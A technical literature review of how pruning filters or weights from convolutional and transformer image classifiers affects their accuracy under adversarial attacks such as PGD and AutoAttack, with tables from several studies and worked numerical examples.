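Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Beyond Pruning Criteria*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to how they rank filters and too little to how they fine-tune. They pruned channels from ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MobileViT-xs, a small network that combines convolutions with a transformer. They chose channels at random or by one of four criteria, including the size of the weights and the Taylor criterion, which estimates how much removing a channel would change the loss.

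Networks fine-tuned the same way generally reached similar accuracy whichever pruning criterion was used, both on clean images and under FGSM and 20-step PGD at 8/255. Pruning often improved results slightly at compression ratios below 50%, but accuracy and robustness declined beyond 60–70%. These results are averages over three runs. The researchers also considered the optimizer and the schedule for lowering the learning rate important for recovery.

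Jordao and Pedrini's results are consistent with this, since all five of their criteria gave similar FGSM gains after the same kind of fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues found much larger differences between methods, but these may come partly from each method having its own retraining procedure.

The paper's argument changed between versions. The first, from October 2024, emphasised fine-tuning in general but already recommended including attacked images. In its proposed method, 20% of the fine-tuning data was adversarial, generated using FGSM with a perturbation size of 2/255. A later version's default was TRADES, a full adversarial training method that trains the network to classify clean images correctly and to give similar outputs for perturbed copies of those images. That version also added tests with AutoAttack and concluded that pruned networks remain highly vulnerable without fine-tuning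 designed to resist attacks.

That is different from claiming that ordinary fine-tuning determines robustness, as the later version's results for ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet (64×64-pixel images in 200 classes) show. The last column divides accuracy under PGD by clean accuracy.

| Pruning criterion | Operations removed | Fine-tuning images | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 8/255 | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
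| Unpruned | 0% | – | 62.40% | 9.28% | 14.9% |
| Taylor | 74.83% | Clean | 57.01% | 7.46% | 13.1% |
| Weight size | 74.83% | Clean | 57.64% | 8.11% | 14.1% |
| Taylor | 84.03% | Clean | 56.29% | 8.67% | 15.4% |
| Weight size | 84.03% | Clean | 56.59% | 6.01% | 10.6% |
| Taylor | 74.83% | Some attacked | 57.52% | 21.30% | 37.0% |
| Weight size | 74.83% | Some attacked | 57.56% | 21.25% | 36.9% |

After fine-tuning on clean images, the retained share was close to the original network's in three of the four pruned networks. Most of those three networks' drop in accuracy under PGD therefore seems to come from lower clean accuracy. The exception is the network that was pruned by weight size and lost 84% of its operations. It scored 2.7 points below the one pruned with the Taylor criterion, so the choice of channels mattered at least in that case.

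Including attacked images in fine-tuning more than doubled the pruned network's accuracy under PGD. However, there is no result for an unpruned ResNet-50 fine-tuned the same way, so the comparison doesn't show whether pruning makes the network more or less robust.

The attack results may also be unreliable. The later version reports that an unpruned ResNet on CIFAR-10 had 92.26% clean accuracy and 10.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, where a network with standard training would normally score close to zero. Either the attack was weaker than the stated settings imply, or the unpruned network had protection that the paper doesn't describe. In the same table, the results for an unpruned MobileViT on pictures of house numbers exactly match those for VGG-16, which looks like a copying error.

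### When fine-tuning makes fragility worse

Fine-tuning on clean images does not directly optimize for a larger margin. It lowers the loss by widening the logit gap, which it can do by making the network more sensitive to its input. For instance, doubling all the logits doubles both the gap and the gap's Lipschitz constant, leaving every margin unchanged.

In the invented example, deleting filters left a gap of 2.4, a constant of 8 and a guaranteed margin of 0.3. If fine-tuning then raises the gap to 5 and the constant to 20, the guaranteed margin falls to 0.25. If it raises the gap to 5 but the constant only to 10, the guaranteed margin rises to 0.5. Clean accuracy could be the same in both cases.

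*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* provides the main evidence that fine-tuning can do harm. The researchers pruned filters from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at the same ratio in each layer, then fine-tuned it until performance on clean validation images stopped improving. The network lost robustness faster relative to clean accuracy when they fine-tuned it after pruning. They conclude that fine-tuning is a separate source of vulnerability, which they link to a few filters coming to dominate a layer.

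A simpler explanation for this first result is that the network forgot the resistance to attacks it had learned in adversarial training, because clean fine-tuning did nothing to preserve it. Forgetting is less likely to explain why the researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned with attacked images. However, attacked images normally made up half of each batch in their adversarial training, and the clean half could still favour clean accuracy.

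Fine-tuning can also widen the gap between clean accuracy and robustness while raising both. Suppose a heavily pruned network correctly classifies 40% of clean images and 20% of attacked images before fine-tuning, and 80% and 25% afterwards. The share of its accuracy that it keeps under attack falls from 50% to 31%, but an engineer would still prefer the fine-tuned network because it classifies more images of both kinds correctly.

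*Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a more favourable result for adversarial fine-tuning. It compared no fine-tuning, clean fine-tuning and adversarial fine-tuning after structured and unstructured pruning. These networks had also been adversarially trained before pruning, and adversarial fine-tuning preserved their robustness best. The two papers are compatible because adversarial fine-tuning could still restore clean accuracy more fully than robustness, even if it works better than the other two options. Neither result shows what clean fine-tuning does to a network that had only standard training.

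### The missing comparison

To find out, researchers would need to compare four versions of the same trained network. The following median margins are invented:

| | No further training | 200 more epochs on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Pruned | 0.12 | 0.16 |

After the same amount of further training, the pruned network was slightly more robust than the unpruned one, with a margin of 0.16 rather than 0.15. Most studies instead compare the pruned and fine-tuned network (bottom right) with the unpruned network before further training (top left). Here, that comparison makes pruning appear to reduce the margin from 0.20 to 0.16, although further training alone reduced it to 0.15. Deletion alone reduced the margin the most, and fine-tuning recovered half of that loss.

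To find out why the margins changed, researchers could also record each image's logit gap, g(x), and the length of the gap's gradient with respect to the image, ‖∇g(x)‖₂. Dividing the gap by the gradient's length gives a rough estimate of the margin, which is exact if the gap is a linear function of the image. A smaller gap after deletion would suggest that the network had lost evidence for the right class, while a longer gradient would suggest that it had become more sensitive, perhaps because filters no longer cancel each other's effects. Gradients can mislead, so researchers would still need strong attacks to check that the actual margins changed in the same way.

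## Are networks that prune well already more sensitive?

A pruned network may be fragile because the original was already fragile. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey et al., 2025; published at ICLR 2026) argues that the property that makes a network easy to prune also makes it easy to attack. If a few filters hold most of a layer's weight, an engineer can delete the others with little loss of accuracy. But the filters that remain amplify certain small changes in their input.

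### Measuring concentration

Barsbey and colleagues start with the ℓ1 norm of each filter, the same sum s that Li and colleagues used to rank filters. Suppose a layer has h filters with sums s₁ to sₕ, from largest to smallest. If an engineer keeps the k largest, the share of the total that goes is

τ = (sₖ₊₁ + … + sₕ) / (s₁ + … + sₕ)

For a given k, a smaller τ means a more compressible layer. The value of τ depends only on how the weight is distributed among the filters, so doubling every weight leaves it unchanged.

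Two layers can have the same τ and still look quite different. If four filters have sums of 10, 2, 1 and 1, keeping two of them loses 2/14 of the total, or about 14%. Sums of 6, 6, 1 and 1 give the same result, although no single filter dominates that layer. A second number, the spread, captures the difference:

β = 1 − sₖ / s₁

With k = 2, the spread is 0.8 in the first layer and 0 in the second.

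### From concentration to amplification

As with Guo and colleagues' linear classifier, if every value entering a layer changes by at most ε, a filter's output changes by at most ε times the filter's ℓ1 norm. Let W be the matrix that has one filter's weights in each row. Its ℓ∞ operator norm is the most that any output can change per unit of ε, which is simply the largest row sum:

‖W‖∞ = s₁

A 4×4 matrix of ones has the same overall scale as a 4×4 matrix with one row of twos and zeros everywhere else, since both have a Frobenius norm of 4. But the largest row sum is 4 in the first and 8 in the second. Deleting the three rows of zeros from the second matrix doesn't change what the layer computes. It also leaves the row that sums to 8, so the pruned network is just as sensitive.

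An ℓ1 ranking therefore never removes the filter that sets the layer's norm, whereas random pruning sometimes does. This could be one reason random filter pruning did best against the Carlini–Wagner attack at high compression rates in Merkle and colleagues' experiments. However, the randomly pruned networks were also more accurate on clean images.

The theorem for a layer with h inputs and h outputs is

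‖W‖∞ ≤ (1 − τ) / (1 − β) × (√(h·kᵣ) + h·τᵣ) / k × ‖W‖_F

Its first part follows from the definitions. The k largest filters hold a share 1 − τ of the total S, and none of them has a sum below (1 − β) × s₁. So k × (1 − β) × s₁ can't exceed (1 − τ) × S, which gives an upper limit on s₁. The remaining terms limit S itself:

- ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the layer's weights.
- kᵣ is the number of large weights that one keeps within each row.
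- τᵣ is the ℓ2 norm of the row's other weights, divided by the ℓ2 norm of the whole row.

Concentrating the weight in a few filters raises the limit, because (1 − τ) / k is the average share that each dominant filter holds. A wide spread raises it further. Concentrating the weight within each row lowers the limit, because kᵣ can then be smaller. A third matrix, with a single 4 and zeros elsewhere, shows this. The limits in the table use k = 1.

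| 4×4 matrix | Frobenius norm | τ | kᵣ | Limit from the theorem | Actual ‖W‖∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 4 | 75% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One row of twos | 4 | 0% | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| A single 4 | 4 | 0% | 1 | 8 | 4 |

On this account, removing individual weights can help against ℓ∞ attacks even when concentrating weight in whole filters hurts, which fits Guo and colleagues' case for sparse networks. Barsbey and colleagues tested the idea by penalizing the size of individual weights, which encourages sparsity. The penalty offset some of the harm from concentrated rows.

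The upper limit can be far from the true value, as the second row of the table shows. The paper also proves a lower limit, which in its simplest form is (1 − τ) / k × ‖W‖_F. Without assumptions about sparsity within the rows, the upper limit is h / (1 − β) times the lower one, or at least 64 times for a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs. Concentration raises both limits, but they are so far apart that a concentrated layer can still have a smaller norm than an even one. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether concentration makes real networks fragile.

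### Training ResNet-18 to concentrate its filters

Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty added to the loss to produce networks with different degrees of concentration. For each layer, the penalty is the ℓ1 norm of the list of filter norms divided by the list's ℓ2 norm. This ratio is 2 for four filters of equal norm and 1 when only one filter is non-zero, so lowering it concentrates weight in fewer filters. A coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty.

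Group lasso, the more common penalty for this purpose, also shrinks the weights overall, which can make a network less sensitive and so hide the effect of concentration. When the researchers tried ordinary group lasso, accuracy under attack rose slightly at very low penalty strengths, then fell as the penalty increased.

They attacked the networks with Auto-PGD. For networks with standard training, they cut the ℓ∞ budget from the usual 8/255 to 2/255 and the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 0.125, so that accuracy under attack would not start near zero. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack rose slightly at first and then fell. The retained share (accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy) also fell. The paper shows the ResNet-18 results as curves, without exact values.

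The pattern was the same under FGSM, Square Attack, AutoAttack and another gradient-based method. Since Square Attack uses no gradients, misleading gradients probably don't explain it. A wide 101-layer ResNet trained on house numbers and a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 gave similar results, though VGG-16 didn't show the slight rise at the start.

Exact figures are available for two transformers, a vision transformer (ViT) and a Swin Transformer. These image classifiers are built mainly from layers other than convolutions, and rows of a weight matrix take the place of filters. The researchers fine-tuned versions already trained on ImageNet with increasing penalties, using CIFAR-10 for the ViT and images of house numbers for the Swin Transformer.

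| Penalty α | ViT, clean | ViT, under attack | ViT, retained share | Swin, clean | Swin, under attack | Swin, retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 41.6% | 88.9% | 38.4% | 43.2% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 87.7% | 36.0% | 41.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 40.1% | 88.7% | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 24.5% | 88.0% | 32.6% | 37.0% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 14.1% | 88.1% | 15.5% | 17.6% |
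| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 13.4% | 87.5% | 8.3% | 9.5% |

(The paper's own table swaps the ViT's retained shares at 0.001 and 0.005.)

As the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the Swin Transformer lost more than half of its accuracy under attack, while its clean accuracy stayed at about 88%. At penalties up to 0.005, neither network lost more than 3 points of accuracy under attack, so mild concentration seems to reduce robustness only slightly.

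Concentration can also arise without a penalty. In a small network for handwritten digits, raising the learning rate improved robustness at first, but the benefit disappeared once the higher rate began to concentrate the rows. The harm also carried over to a new task. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and then replaced only its final layer to classify CIFAR-10, the more concentrated networks were again easier to attack.

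### Do attacks use the sensitive directions?

A penalty may change a network in several ways, so falling accuracy under attack doesn't prove that concentration is the cause. Barsbey and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in networks with a single hidden layer of 400 units, where they could track each perturbation. In these networks, they concentrated the singular values instead of the rows. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. A matrix with only a few large ones is close to low-rank, so a product of much smaller matrices can approximate it.

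They then compared 100 perturbations on CIFAR-10 with the layer's 20 strongest directions. The perturbations were spread across all 20 in the ordinary network but lay mostly along a few strong ones in the concentrated network. In the concentrated network, the perturbations also caused a larger change in the hidden layer's output, relative to its output for the clean image.

On one example image, PGD converged on the strongest direction by its sixth step. A score-based attack that estimates gradients from random changes also found the vulnerable directions, but needed about 200 steps. A random change that points even slightly along a sensitive direction affects the scores more than others do, so it gets more weight in the estimate. This suggests that hiding the gradients would slow an attacker without removing the weakness. These results are good evidence for the mechanism in a small network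 with concentrated singular values, but a ResNet with concentrated filters has many more layers in which the effect could build up or fade.

Universal perturbations apply one pattern to many images, so they should work well if the weak directions belong to the weights rather than to particular images. The researchers compared two ways of making a network more sensitive: raising the overall scale of its weights and concentrating them in a few rows. Both lowered accuracy under ordinary attacks, but only concentrating the weights also made universal perturbations effective. They found this first in a fully connected network, where each unit receives every output of the previous layer, and then in ResNet-18.

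Training ResNet-18 against universal perturbations evened out the dominant filters, making their spread β much smaller than training against ordinary FGSM perturbations did. So concentration makes universal perturbations more likely.

### Deleting filters from a concentrated network

Most of these comparisons use unpruned networks. In the most relevant exception, Barsbey and colleagues removed a growing share of filters from every layer of two ResNet-18s adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, one without the penalty and one with α = 0.1.

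Before pruning, the concentrated network was less accurate than the ordinary network on both clean and attacked images, and it didn't reach the ordinary network's unpruned accuracy on either at any pruning ratio. But as more filters were removed, the ordinary network lost accuracy on both, while the concentrated network lost considerably less.

Comparing each network only with its own unpruned version would be misleading. Suppose the ordinary network classifies 50% of attacked images correctly and the concentrated one 40%, and that heavy pruning lowers these figures to 20% and 38%. Pruning looks harmless for the concentrated network because it loses only 2 points, but training it that way had already lowered its accuracy on attacked images by 10 points. The ordinary network is the better choice for a device with room for the full network, while the concentrated one is better if the device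 needs heavy pruning.

This is consistent with the theorem in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, because the extra sensitivity comes from the training that made the rows unequal, not from deleting rows.

Concentration in the original network can't explain much of the disagreement over filter pruning. Zhong and colleagues started from the same trained network wherever they could, so FPGM and LRF should have started with the same concentration in ResNet-56. Yet the two pruned networks ended up almost 18 points apart under FGSM. Concentration could explain that gap only if one method's retraining produced it and the other's didn't, and the study doesn't report measuring this.

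SFP is also an awkward case. It sets filters to zero during training, which should make the network rely on the remaining filters, but the ResNet-56 it pruned did slightly better than the original under FGSM. The pruning may have been too mild to matter, since about half of the operations remained.

### Evening out the dominant filters

The theory suggests several ways to make a network easier to prune without making it so fragile, including varying the share of filters removed from each layer. Removing the same share everywhere can create a bottleneck in a layer whose filters all matter. Barsbey and colleagues instead choose a single value of τ for the whole network and remove as many of the smallest filters from each layer as that value allows.

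With τ at 15%, a layer with sums of 10, 2, 1 and 1 loses its two smallest filters, which hold 14% of the total. A layer with four equal filters loses none, because each holds 25%. The program tries different values of τ and keeps the one that brings the network closest to the target pruning ratio.

Another remedy, applied during training, penalises the variance among the norms of the largest 5% of each layer's filters. This lowers the spread β without making the layer as a whole more concentrated. With both remedies, a mildly concentrated ResNet-18 kept much more of its accuracy as pruning increased.

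The researchers also measured the operator norms of ResNet-18s pruned by two existing methods designed with robustness in mind: HARP, which uses adversarial training, and the grouped kernel pruning of Zhong and colleagues, which doesn't. Both gave lower norms than simpler pruning did, although neither aims to control them. Lower layer norms are therefore plausibly part of the reason grouped kernel pruning is sometimes more robust than filter pruning, but this doesn't establish the cause, because the two ways of pruning also change the network in other respects.

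### From one layer to a whole ResNet

We can infer little about a network from the theorem about a single layer without knowing what the next layer does with the output. Suppose the layer after each 4×4 matrix adds the four outputs with weights of 1, and every input rises by ε. The matrix of ones raises each output by 4ε, so the sum rises by 16ε. The matrix with one row of twos raises a single output by 8ε, so the sum rises by only 8ε, even though this matrix has twice the norm. It also halves the sum for a clean image, so if the decision depends only on the sign of the sum, both networks have the same margin.

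Barsbey and colleagues allow for this with a correction factor for neighbouring layers, which is small when the directions that one layer amplifies are not the ones to which the next layer responds. For a network with two classes, they show that

loss under attack ≤ clean loss + ε × L × ‖c‖₁

where the attack has an ℓ∞ budget of ε, L is their limit on the Lipschitz constant of all the layers before the last, and c holds the last layer's weights. In small networks that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, the corresponding ℓ2 limit rose and fell with the measured effect of the attack but was about ten times too large. The correction factor itself showed no consistent trend as the networks became more concentrated. But training a network to keep it low made concentrated networks more robust, so the way layers fit together seems to matter in practice.

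The proof covers fully connected networks and leaves out the shortcuts and batch normalization of a ResNet. Batch normalization is a particular problem for a theory based on filter norms. If all the weights of a filter are halved, the mean and standard deviation of its channel halve too, so normalization restores the original output almost exactly. Rescaling a layer's filters could therefore make the layer look more or less concentrated without changing any of the network's decisions.

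*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports a related problem in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Capping the norms of the convolutional layers should have made the network more robust, but the norms of the batch normalization layers grew in response. The combined norm may have fallen a little, and robustness improved only slightly. This suggests that a filter's weights alone are not enough to judge sensitivity.

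However, rescaling can't explain the ResNet-18 results. Changing only the scale of a network's filters would not make it easier to attack, and these networks did become easier to attack, so the penalty must have changed what they computed. The experiments therefore make the evidence that strongly concentrated ResNets are more fragile stronger than it would be from the theory alone. It is much less clear how concentrated ordinary ResNets are without any penalty, and whether that is enough to make them more fragile.

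Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that a practical pruning method may make a layer more unequal, which hurts robustness, while also shrinking the weights overall or closing off directions that clean images never use, which could help.

### Low rank and the condition number

Studies of low-rank compression have reached conflicting conclusions on this question. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that compressing language models this way made their accuracy fall less under attack. It attributes this to a lower condition number, since dropping the smallest singular values raises the smallest one left. It relies on 2023 work by Savostianova and colleagues. Barsbey and colleagues cite the same work to warn that low-rank networks may amplify small changes more.

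Both can be right, because cutting directions out of a finished matrix differs from training a matrix to have few of them. Take a matrix with singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 0.1, and a condition number of 40:

| | Singular values | Condition number | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2, 1, 0.1 | 40 | 4 |
| Smallest value removed | 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Same Frobenius norm, one direction | 4.58 | 1 | 4.58 |

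Removing the smallest singular value lowers the condition number without making the matrix stretch anything more. Concentrating the same total weight in one direction gives the lowest possible condition number, counting only the directions that remain, but also the largest stretch. This last matrix would therefore rank as the safest by condition number alone but the most dangerous by operator norm.

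A training method can try to control such measures directly. In *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake limit the condition number of each layer's compressed core during training. They report that this makes compressed networks less sensitive to attacks without lowering clean accuracy. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) argues that a structural constraint tightens the upper bound on sensitivity if it lowers the relevant norms. So a network can be compact without being fragile, as long as training doesn't compensate for the missing directions by strengthening the rest.

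Norms may not be the whole explanation either. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) narrowed a bottleneck inside vision transformers and compared adversarial attacks with ordinary damage such as blur and noise. As the bottleneck tightened, accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack was low at every width. The paper concludes that the weakness comes from features that share directions and interfere with one another, rather than from lost capacity. But accuracy under attack had little room to fall, so the test could easily miss any extra harm from narrowing the network.

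## Networks trained to resist attacks

A loss of robustness is easiest to measure in a network that was robust before pruning. Strong attacks already reduce a standard ResNet's accuracy to almost zero, so pruning can hardly lower it further. An adversarially trained ResNet typically still classifies 40% to 50% of images correctly under AutoAttack.

Results from adversarially trained networks may not carry over to standard ones. Adversarial training needs more capacity than standard training, so losing filters may harm these networks more. Researchers also usually fine-tune the pruned networks on attacked images, which could repair damage that fine-tuning on clean images would leave.

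### One wide ResNet, two kinds of adversarial training

Wang and colleagues also pruned two adversarially trained versions of their wide ResNet, WRN-28-4. One learned from images attacked with FGSM and the other from images attacked with PGD, and both saw clean images as well. These are the results for filter pruning:

| Training | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | FGSM, largest budget | PGD |
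|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 87.3% | 55.1% | 47.1% |
| PGD | 50% | 87.3% | 55.1% | 47.8% |
| FGSM | 0% | 91.2% | 55.4% | 41.5% |
| FGSM | 60% | 91.4% | 42.2% | 27.5% |

Pruning removed half of the PGD-trained network's parameters without lowering its accuracy in any of these tests. Its accuracy under PGD rose by 0.7 points, which is small enough to be chance. The FGSM-trained network lost a third of its accuracy under PGD after pruning, although its clean accuracy rose slightly.

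The type of training may not fully explain this contrast, because the FGSM-trained network also lost more parameters. FGSM training can also make a network resistant to single-step attacks but not to PGD, so the further FGSM training after pruning could have lowered accuracy under PGD even if no filters had been removed.

On MNIST, filter pruning made a three-layer network more vulnerable to attack even with PGD training. The unpruned network correctly classified 99.0% of clean images and 92.5% of attacked ones. With 40% of its parameters removed, these figures were 99.0% and 87.3%, and with 65% removed, they were 98.9% and 75.4%. Removing 94% of the individual weights instead left accuracy under PGD attack at 90.6%.

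Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness starts to fall at lower pruning ratios than clean accuracy does, which they attribute to lost capacity. But when they removed between 80% and 94% of the individual weights from a PGD-trained wide ResNet, its clean accuracy fell and its accuracy under attack rose. For filter pruning of a ResNet-18, *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* found that robustness fell faster once the network had been fine-tuned, so which measure falls first seems to depend on the network and the procedure.

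### Pruning a large network or training a small one

Another way to get a small robust network is to train one directly. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares this with pruning a larger network during adversarial training.

Their method keeps two versions of each layer's weights. The first, θ, learns from attacked images. The second, z, may contain only a fixed number of non-zero filters. A third set of numbers, u, keeps a running total of the differences between them. The program repeats three steps:

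θ ← the weights that minimise E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)] + (ρ/2) · ‖θ − z + u‖²

z ← θ + u, with all but the largest filters set to zero

u ← u + θ − z

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) splits a problem into steps. The first step here is ordinary adversarial training with an added penalty of strength ρ. The penalty pulls the weakest filters toward zero while the network is still learning to resist attacks, so removing them at the end should change little.

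The researchers pruned filters from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, leaving the same share in every layer. They also adversarially trained narrower ResNets from scratch. The attack was ten-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Share of ResNet-18's filters | Trained at this size, clean | Trained at this size, PGD | Pruned from full size, clean | Pruned from full size, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.71% | 49.31% | – | – |
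| 1/2 | 77.26% | 47.28% | 81.83% | 48.00% |
| 1/4 | 77.35% | 44.99% | 78.85% | 47.19% |
| 1/8 | 71.16% | 42.45% | 71.80% | 42.86% |
| 1/16 | 57.16% | 34.40% | 64.17% | 37.99% |

The pruned network was more accurate than the one trained at the same size in every row, on both clean and attacked images. Compared with the full network, removing half of the filters lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on clean images and 1.3 points under PGD. Removing three-quarters lowered it by 3.9 points on clean images and 2.1 points under PGD.

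In all nine networks, accuracy under PGD is between 58% and 61% of clean accuracy. So although heavy pruning made this ResNet less accurate overall, it doesn't seem to have made the remaining correct answers easier for an attack to change.

The comparison between pruned and small networks warrants caution for two reasons. Ye and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by its loss on the test images, which makes all the results look slightly better than they should. They also limited the number of filters in each layer separately, without requiring the layers in a stage to lose the same channels. As a result, the shortcuts in a pruned network could carry more channels than those in a network built narrow from the start.

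The MNIST results give the clearest explanation for pruning's advantage. The smallest networks, when trained against PGD from random weights, gave every image the same label and scored 11.35%. A network four times as wide, pruned to the same size, scored 96.2% on clean images and 89.4% under PGD. The small network could therefore represent a robust classifier, but training from random weights almost never found one, even with seven ways of choosing those weights.

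Starting the smallest network with some of a larger network's initial weights didn't help either. Ye and colleagues suggest that extra filters make adversarial training easier, even if the finished network can do without some of them. This complicates the capacity explanation, since a network may need more capacity to learn a robust classifier than to store one.

On CIFAR-10, even the narrowest ResNet learned something when trained directly, so a complete failure to learn can't explain the advantage of pruning there. The starting network didn't need to be very large. Pruning a ResNet twice as wide down to the narrowest size gave 37.90% accuracy under PGD, about the same as pruning the full ResNet-18 to a sixteenth of its width.

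### Using attacked images to choose what to remove

ADMM still removes the filters or weights with the smallest magnitudes. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead selects what to remove based on the loss on attacked images. Its main experiments prune individual weights.

HYDRA starts with an adversarially trained network, freezes its weights and gives each one a score. The scores are initially proportional to the weights. At each step, HYDRA attacks a reduced network containing only the weights with the largest scores, then adjusts every score to lower the loss. Because this includes the scores of unused weights, a weight that drops out can return. After 20 epochs, HYDRA removes the lowest-scoring weights and fine-tunes the rest on attacked images for 100 epochs.

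The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD for WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10. The attack used 50 steps, ten restarts and a budget of 8/255.

| Individual weights removed | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.6% / 57.2% | 85.6% / 57.2% |
| 90% | 82.8% / 53.8% | 83.7% / 55.2% |
| 95% | 79.3% / 48.8% | 82.7% / 54.2% |
| 99% | 66.6% / 36.1% | 75.6% / 47.3% |

Removing 95% of the network's weights with HYDRA lowered its accuracy under attack by 3 points, compared with more than 8 points when the smallest weights were removed instead.

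Removing filters reduced robustness much more than removing individual weights. The paper's one filter-pruning test used VGG-16, not a ResNet. Removing half of the network's filters by magnitude lowered accuracy under PGD from about 51% to 34.7%, and using HYDRA instead lowered it to 38.0%. When HYDRA removed 90% of the same network's individual weights, accuracy under PGD was still 49.5%. The success of unstructured pruning is therefore weak evidence about filter pruning.

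Sehwag and colleagues also applied HYDRA to a VGG-16 with standard training, which had 0% accuracy under PGD. They removed half of the individual weights without fine-tuning the rest, and accuracy under PGD rose to 43.5%. Using attacked images to choose which weights to keep can evidently act as a form of adversarial training. If a network pruned this way becomes more robust, the gain may come from how the weights were chosen rather than from having fewer of them.

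### Stronger attacks and images near the boundary

Most of these results rely on PGD. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023), in *Samples on Thin Ice*, retested networks from three methods with an extended version of AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The methods were ADMM, HYDRA and ATMC, which combines adversarial training with pruning and lower-precision weights. These are six of the twelve networks:

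| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 90% | 43.37% | 44.07% |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 95% | 44.17% | 43.00% |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 90% | 41.83% | 36.90% |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 95% | 42.75% | 35.70% |
| HYDRA, WRN-28-4 | 90% | 55.20% | 52.80% |
| HYDRA, WRN-28-4 | 95% | 54.20% | 50.90% |

AutoAttack gave a lower robustness figure for eleven of the twelve networks, by up to 7 points. For every method and architecture, the drop was larger at 95% pruning than at 90%, so weaker attacks may understate the harm from heavy pruning. But the retest didn't include the unpruned networks, so it doesn't show how much robustness pruning removed.

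Piras and colleagues also examined which unmodified images the pruned networks got wrong. They estimated each image's distance from the unpruned network's decision boundary, using an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. They compared the distances of images that only the unpruned network classified correctly with those of images that both networks classified correctly.

Pruning 90% of the WRN-28-4's weights caused it to misclassify 3.17% of the test images that it had classified correctly before, and corrected its errors on another 1.51% of the test images. A randomly chosen image that became misclassified was closer to the original decision boundary than a randomly chosen image that stayed correct 95.5% of the time. Across the twelve networks, this figure ranged from 89% to 96%. Images that pruning corrected also tended to be near the boundary, but less strongly.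 Pruning seems to shift the boundary slightly, which mainly affects images that were already close to it.

A similar shift in margins could lower accuracy under attack by affecting a different group of images. Suppose pruning reduces every margin by 1/255 and the attacker's budget is 8/255. Images with margins below 1/255 become misclassified, which lowers clean accuracy, while those with margins between 8/255 and 9/255 become vulnerable to the attack, which lowers accuracy under attack. If 3% of images are in the first group and 5% are in the second, accuracy under attack falls faster, but if the percentages are reversed, clean accuracy does. This could be one reason studies disagree about which declines first.

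Piras and colleagues suggest weighting each image according to its distance from the decision boundary when training pruned networks, but they leave this for future work.

### Filter pruning under AutoAttack

The same group's later benchmark, *Adversarial Pruning*, provides more direct evidence about filter pruning. It tested four methods on ResNet-18, using AutoAttack at 8/255 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack. The pruning ratios appear to be shares of filters, since the benchmark measures pruning in whatever units a method removes.

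| Method | Unpruned | 50% removed | 75% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 79.06% / 44.42% | 79.27% / 42.68% | 78.81% / 40.79% | 70.53% / 37.30% |
| HARP | 81.30% / 49.48% | 77.38% / 42.73% | 80.06% / 42.09% | 77.88% / 41.59% |
| PwoA | 81.30% / 49.48% | 83.44% / 44.79% | 81.77% / 37.85% | 76.41% / 28.56% |
| TwinRep | – | 79.90% / 45.58% | 79.37% / 45.21% | 78.41% / 44.30% |

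HARP learns both what to remove and how much to remove from each layer. PwoA fine-tunes the pruned network to copy the outputs of a robust unpruned one. TwinRep represents each weight as the product of two trained numbers, which tends to keep weights small and makes pruning less disruptive.

The three methods with an unpruned baseline all lost accuracy under attack at every pruning ratio. Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain this, because with half of the filters removed, ADMM and PwoA were slightly more accurate than their unpruned baselines on clean images but lost 1.7 and 4.7 points under AutoAttack. This is some of the best evidence that filter pruning can make a ResNet more fragile, because AutoAttack is a strong attack and the methods were designed to preserve robustness.

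The loss isn't always proportional to the amount of pruning. HARP lost 6.8 points when it removed half of the filters, but only another 1.1 points between 50% and 90% pruning. Much of HARP's loss may come from the retraining, since one would expect it to grow more if the missing filters caused all of it. PwoA lost another 16 points between 50% and 90%.

Removing individual weights usually did less harm than removing filters. At 90% pruning, HARP networks had 45.40% accuracy under AutoAttack when individual weights were removed and 41.59% when filters were removed. For ADMM, the figures were 43.68% and 37.30%. TwinRep was the exception, doing slightly better when filters were removed.

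### Newer methods from 2025

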